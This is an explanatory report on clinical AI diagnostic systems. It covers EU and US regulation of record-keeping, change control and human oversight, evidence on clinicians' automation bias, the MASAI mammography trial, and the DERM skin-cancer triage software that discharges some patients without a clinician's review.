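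A single-stage system can therefore meet the duty without adding an intermediate step. In a pipeline, a gate's decision to stop a case seems relevant to identifying risks, so it would be hard to justify leaving it out of the log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends logging each use of the model and giving every dataset a unique identifier, so that developers can trace a bad result to its input and the training data. More detailed official guidance may take a while. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

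For medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. This is 12 months later than previously scheduled and applies to devices that need an outside body's approval under EU device law, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*. Systems already on the market by that date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Replacing a stage could count as such a change, which might discourage developers from improving old products. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

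These duties may change before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify which of the Act's requirements it will limit where device law already gives equal protection. These limits could cover record-keeping. During the negotiations, members of the European Parliament proposed exempting medical devices from most of the high-risk rules. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the safeguards. The final amendments moved machinery to the exempt list, but not medical devices.

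The Commission's separate proposal to reform device law would still make that move. The high-risk rules would then apply to medical devices only if a later act said so, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. In December 2026, the Parliament's health committee supported removing duplicate requirements and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee's position, which is not yet law, would also allow some updates without a complete new assessment.

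### Planned changes in the United States and Europe

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device and, if the FDA accepts it, later make the planned changes without a new submission. According to the FDA's December 2024 guidance, the plan should include a description of each change, the methods for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The assessment should also cover interactions between changes, which are the main danger when a developer updates several stages.

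The EU AI Act has a similar principle. Under the definition that applies to Article 12, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A developer could therefore plan from the start to retrain one stage for new cameras. Such a plan is easier to describe for a separate stage than for a single network, because any retraining of a single network may alter every diagnosis. In both cases, the developer still needs to test the whole system.

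None of these rules favors single-stage or multi-stage systems. The amended EU Act uses a list of codes to show which kinds of AI each approval body is competent to assess. The codes separate hand-written expert systems from machine learning and generative AI, and put agentic AI in a group for emerging technologies. A retinopathy grader gets the same image-processing code however many learned stages it has.

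## Where clinicians can check and overrule

A clinician using a diagnostic system often has only minutes to decide about a patient. She can prevent a mistake only if the design lets her step in before it takes effect. With a concept bottleneck, for example, she can correct an intermediate output and have the system recalculate the diagnosis. She might also review the final result, either for every patient or only for those the system refers to her.

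| Where the clinician steps in | Skill she needs | Patients she has to check | Errors she can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting an intermediate output | Reading the image in detail | All | Mistakes in later stages, unless she also checks the result |
| Reviewing the final result | Making the diagnosis herself | All | Mistakes she would make too, or accepts on trust |
| Reviewing only cases passed on | Making the diagnosis, for a harder mix of patients | Some | Every patient the system wrongly cleared |

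Clinicians cannot correct an intermediate output in a single-stage system. They can in a multi-stage system, but this usually takes the most time per patient of any form of review because there is more to check; a Moorfields tissue map, for example, covers 128 slices. Reviewing only the cases the system passes on to them takes the least time overall, which makes it attractive to a hospital short of specialists.

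A readable tissue map helps only someone who can also read the underlying scan. For the 84-year-old man at Moorfields, a retina specialist could compare the suspicious area of the map with the scan and decide whether the label was right. A nurse would see the same coloured patch but couldn't judge the label, and might trust the referral more because it came with a detailed picture. She could still check that the photograph is sharp and shows the right eye, and that the result fits what the patient has told her. The trained health workers who used DeepDR's highlighted lesions can check more than the nurse but less than the specialist.

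Review also has a cost, because a reviewer can overrule a correct answer. Suppose the system is wrong for a share $e$ of patients. The reviewer corrects a share $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $h$ of the right ones. The final error rate is

$$e(1-c)+(1-e)h$$

Review lowers the system's error rate $e$ only if $h<ec/(1-e)$, where $c$ is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and $h$ is the share of right answers she overrules. If the system is wrong for 5% of patients and she corrects half of those errors, she can overrule at most 2.6% of the right answers before review adds more errors than it removes. If the system is wrong for only 1%, the limit falls to 0.5%, so a more accurate system needs a more careful reviewer. The formula counts all errors equally, but a clinic may accept several unnecessary referrals to avoid one missed cancer.

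### Automation bias and experience

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence speaks against it. It lowers $c$ in the formula. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) by having 27 radiologists sort mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

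| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. The very experienced group had only five radiologists, and they all knew that no patient would be affected. The categories are also finer than the decision to call a woman back for more tests, so some of these errors would not have changed anyone's care.

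Clinicians trained in using AI still seem to be misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training. For half of them, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. The trial used text instead of images, so it is more relevant to systems such as AI Consult.

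*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians recognize bad advice from a model. In the study, 457 US hospital clinicians judged why patients had trouble breathing, and they were right 73.0% of the time without AI. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with a heatmap explaining its answer. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The heatmaps were supposed to expose the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the chest X-ray, but few clinicians seem to have benefited.

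An explanation can also make clinicians accept advice too readily. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues showed 220 physicians simulated AI advice on chest X-rays. When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time if they saw a box around the suspicious area and 85.3% if they saw comparisons with typical examples. But the box led physicians to accept advice faster, whether it was right or wrong.

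These explanations were added to a finished answer, whereas the highlighted patches in Djoumessi and colleagues' study were built into the system. That study included too few wrong answers to show whether built-in explanations protect clinicians better. None of these studies let clinicians correct an intermediate output and rerun the system, so we don't know whether making corrections would make clinicians more critical than looking at an explanation does. On present evidence, explanations help people use good advice more than they protect them from bad advice.

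### MASAI: a risk score that sets the number of readers

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the largest trial of AI in image reading, radiologists made the final decision on whether to recall each woman. European breast screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored below 10, and two read the rest, about 7%. If the program could not produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

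Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain that they wanted the score to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is rare among low-scoring mammograms should help radiologists raise fewer false alarms, and knowing that it is common among high-scoring ones should help them miss fewer cancers. For scores of 8 or more, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists had to read the mammogram without the marks before turning them on. This let them form their own opinion before seeing the marks, although they had already seen the score.

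The full results are in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). An interval cancer is one that screening missed and a doctor diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table's interval cancer counts are derived from the published rates.

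| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found by screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This result met the trial's main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

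The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to women. Counting both kinds of cancer, doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random allocation should have given the groups similar numbers. AI-supported screening probably found some cancers that would otherwise have appeared after the two years, and perhaps some that would never have caused harm. Detecting either raises the measured sensitivity. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive. Later screening rounds should show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis.

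Radiologists in the trial had instructions to recall any woman in the highest 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group. Lång and colleagues interpret the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that the scores did not cause harmful automation bias. But that rate would only rise if radiologists accepted wrong alarms, not if they missed cancers because a low score made them less careful. The interval cancer rate did not rise overall, though gains among high-scoring women could hide some losses among low-scoring ones.

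The radiologists were also unusually well prepared to disagree with the AI. Fourteen of the 16 had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. They all worked at one centre with one make of machine. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on AI could grow if radiologists come to regard it as safe. The trial did not test the score and the marks separately, so it is unclear which helped.

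Some hospitals might want to let the program clear women with low scores by itself. In an analysis of the first 39,996 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores from 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them, about one for every 5,000 mammograms. If the program had cleared these women, screening would have missed those six of the 244 cancers found, but saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings. In MASAI, a radiologist still read their mammograms. For skin cancer, parts of the National Health Service (NHS) in England already let software clear patients.

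### DERM and discharge without a clinician

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, sorts patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently with suspected skin cancer. NICE, which assesses treatments and technologies for the NHS, describes how it works in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025). A nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens for skin. The software then classifies the lesion as one of several types of cancer, pre-cancer or benign growth. If the lesion has features of more than one type, DERM chooses the most serious.

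If the result is cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. If it is benign, the patient can leave the urgent pathway with written advice about what to watch for, and no clinician needs to look at the photograph. The benign result is then a hard gate, and the patient re-enters the pathway only if they notice a change and return.

Several checks come before the classification. Staff exclude lesions for which DERM is unsuitable, such as those under hair or nails, on the palms or soles, or on mucous membranes. This rules out about a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway. In a study reported by HealthDay (2026), the software then confirmed that the picture came from a dermoscope and was of good enough quality. HealthDay does not name the product, but it is almost certainly DERM, because DERM's maker says it is the only AI system certified for this kind of autonomous use.

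Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London presented the study at a conference in autumn 2026. It covered 8,391 patients at two hospitals, and 86% of those asked agreed to let the software decide. The software judged 37% of patients at one hospital and 32% at the other suitable for discharge. After exclusions, 31% and 25% left without a clinician's review. Remote dermatologists discharged about another quarter of patients at each hospital. The researchers estimated a saving of 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face appointments.

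HealthDay reports that false negatives were rare and that the researchers found no harm "within available follow-up". These findings are less reassuring than they sound, because doctors biopsy or re-examine few patients with a benign result, and a patient with a missed cancer may not return for months or years. La Roche-Posay, a skincare brand owned by L'Oréal, partly funded the work. A conference report also gives less detail than a full paper, so the number of missed cancers and the length of follow-up matter more than the hours saved.

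NICE examined two earlier studies that compared DERM with dermatologists:

| Comparison | DERM sensitivity | Dermatologists' sensitivity | DERM specificity | Dermatologists' specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote review | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Face-to-face review | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

NICE found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but noted that neither study tested whether the two were equivalent. In the face-to-face comparison, a single dermatologist's diagnosis counted as correct for lesions without a biopsy. Helen Marsden led both studies, and HealthDay (2026) lists her as a Skin Analytics employee in its report on a newer version, DERM+. The company reports 97% sensitivity for cancer in NHS services, but only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions had the outcomes needed to calculate it.

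A hospital can add a dermatologist who reviews the benign results too, called a second read. The patient then stays on the urgent pathway if either the software or the dermatologist is suspicious. In a chain of hard gates, by contrast, every stage has to flag the patient. If the software's sensitivity is $s$ and the dermatologist catches a share $r$ of the cancers it misses, the combined sensitivity is

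$$1-(1-s)(1-r)$$

NICE's outside assessors estimated that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which means $r$ is 60%. But at two NHS trusts, the second readers overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges DERM proposed. These reviewers showed little sign of automation bias, and if anything they may have been too cautious.

By a rough calculation, the second read would catch about two more cancers per 1,000 urgent skin referrals, since about 60 of every 1,000 nationally turn out to be cancer. If DERM proposed to discharge 300 of the 1,000, the readers would keep 120 to 150 of them on the pathway, or about 70 to 80 for each extra cancer found. These figures come from different services, and some of the patients kept on may have needed treatment for other skin problems. Still, most of DERM's benefit comes from avoiding such reviews, so a second read for everyone would remove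 much of the reason for using it.

NICE first proposed more research, then decided that the NHS can use DERM for three years while it collects evidence, with regular monitoring of accuracy and a clinician's review for everyone with black or brown skin. Two of the studies NICE examined included almost no one with black skin. NICE updated the guidance in March 2026 without changing the recommendations. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent and that new sites should consider starting with a second read before moving to autonomous use. Clinicians at each site would then see DERM's mistakes before patients depended on its benign results.

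The British Association of Dermatologists recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until more evidence is available, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. An evaluation summary from NIHR ARC KSS, a publicly funded research partnership in south-east England, found that DERM had performed accurately and safely, but the evaluation had little data on the effects of missed cancers.

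Saving specialists' time does not guarantee shorter waits. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) compared waiting times at 24 NHS trusts before and after the trusts adopted an AI system for sorting skin lesions. The share of patients who waited more than 28 days for an answer fell at some trusts and rose at others, with no consistent change overall. The software may still have saved time, since referrals may have risen or dermatologists may have spent the time on other patients.

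The NHS is expanding the programme anyway. In October 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 NHS trusts in south-east England would start using DERM that autumn, extending it to another 9 million people. The company's modelling suggests the software could discharge up to a third of urgent skin referrals before a first outpatient appointment and free 13,500 consultant hours a year.

Skin Analytics also says that DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. This is probably the share of benign results that are right. If so, it is less impressive than it sounds, because only 6% of referred patients have cancer and clearing all of them would be right about 94% of the time. A sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 42% would give 99.5%, so DERM could miss three in every hundred cancers and still meet the claim. The 99.5% figure would also mean that one in 200 people with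 a benign result has cancer. A hospital could monitor this by having dermatologists examine a random sample of discharged patients, but a sample of 600 would contain only about three missed cancers, and detecting a modest fall in accuracy would take thousands of patients.

### The Tsinghua eye clinic and the time that checking takes

Clinicians can oversee a system only if they use it, and extra work may discourage them. NDTV reports on a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which researchers in Beijing built an eye clinic that uses AI for questions before the consultation, scans and follow-up, with doctors still involved in care. The system identified eye diseases such as glaucoma with an AUC above 0.93, after ophthalmologists supplied 1,426 carefully labelled scans to improve it.

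Use of the system nevertheless dropped, and after five months staff used it in only 41 of 1,113 examinations (less than 4%). The researchers then made it faster and reduced the clicks and manual work, and use rose to 259 of 1,126 examinations (23%). The figures come from different periods, so other changes at the clinic may have contributed, but the sixfold increase suggests that the work involved had been an obstacle.

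If staff will not make a few extra clicks to get an answer, they are unlikely to correct an intermediate output for every patient, for example by redrawing a tissue map. Requesting corrections only when the system is uncertain would take less time but would miss confident errors. Doctors' corrections can also improve the system, but the Beijing researchers found that feedback arriving weeks later was hard to use.

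Even after the changes, staff used the AI in only a quarter of examinations. That may have been reasonable, since the system interpreted only the scan, while the doctors also knew the patient's symptoms. The clinical officers in Kenya also often did not follow AI Consult's advice. Low use and partial compliance may therefore be as common in clinics as automation bias is in laboratory tests.

### Legal duties on human oversight

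Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the hospital or other organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties begin in August 2028 for most medical devices.

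The Act does not require a clinician to approve each result, and it requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify individuals from biometric data. A hospital in the EU could therefore probably let software discharge patients as DERM does, if clinicians monitored the results and could suspend the software. The Act also does not require an intermediate output that a clinician can correct. It does require that overseers be kept aware of automation bias, but this may achieve little by itself, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had trained in the use of AI and still followed wrong advice. The requirement that overseers be competent may matter more, because a hospital that made a nurse responsible for overruling a retinal diagnosis would have to show that she could judge it.

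In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device can depend on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports health care professionals' decisions. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, recommends telling her in plain language what information the software used, how it reached its recommendation, what data the developers relied on and how well the software performed in tests. Software for urgent decisions normally remains a device, because a clinician may not have time for such a review.

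The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so a retinopathy grader is a device however many stages it has, even if it displays every lesion it found. The condition that doctors can independently review the software's advice matters more for language models that work from written histories, although the reasons these models give may not be the ones behind their answers. The legal test also concerns how the developer intends clinicians to use the software, while the experiments on automation bias measured what clinicians did. A doctor could have everything she needs to review a product's advice independently and still usually accept it without doing so.
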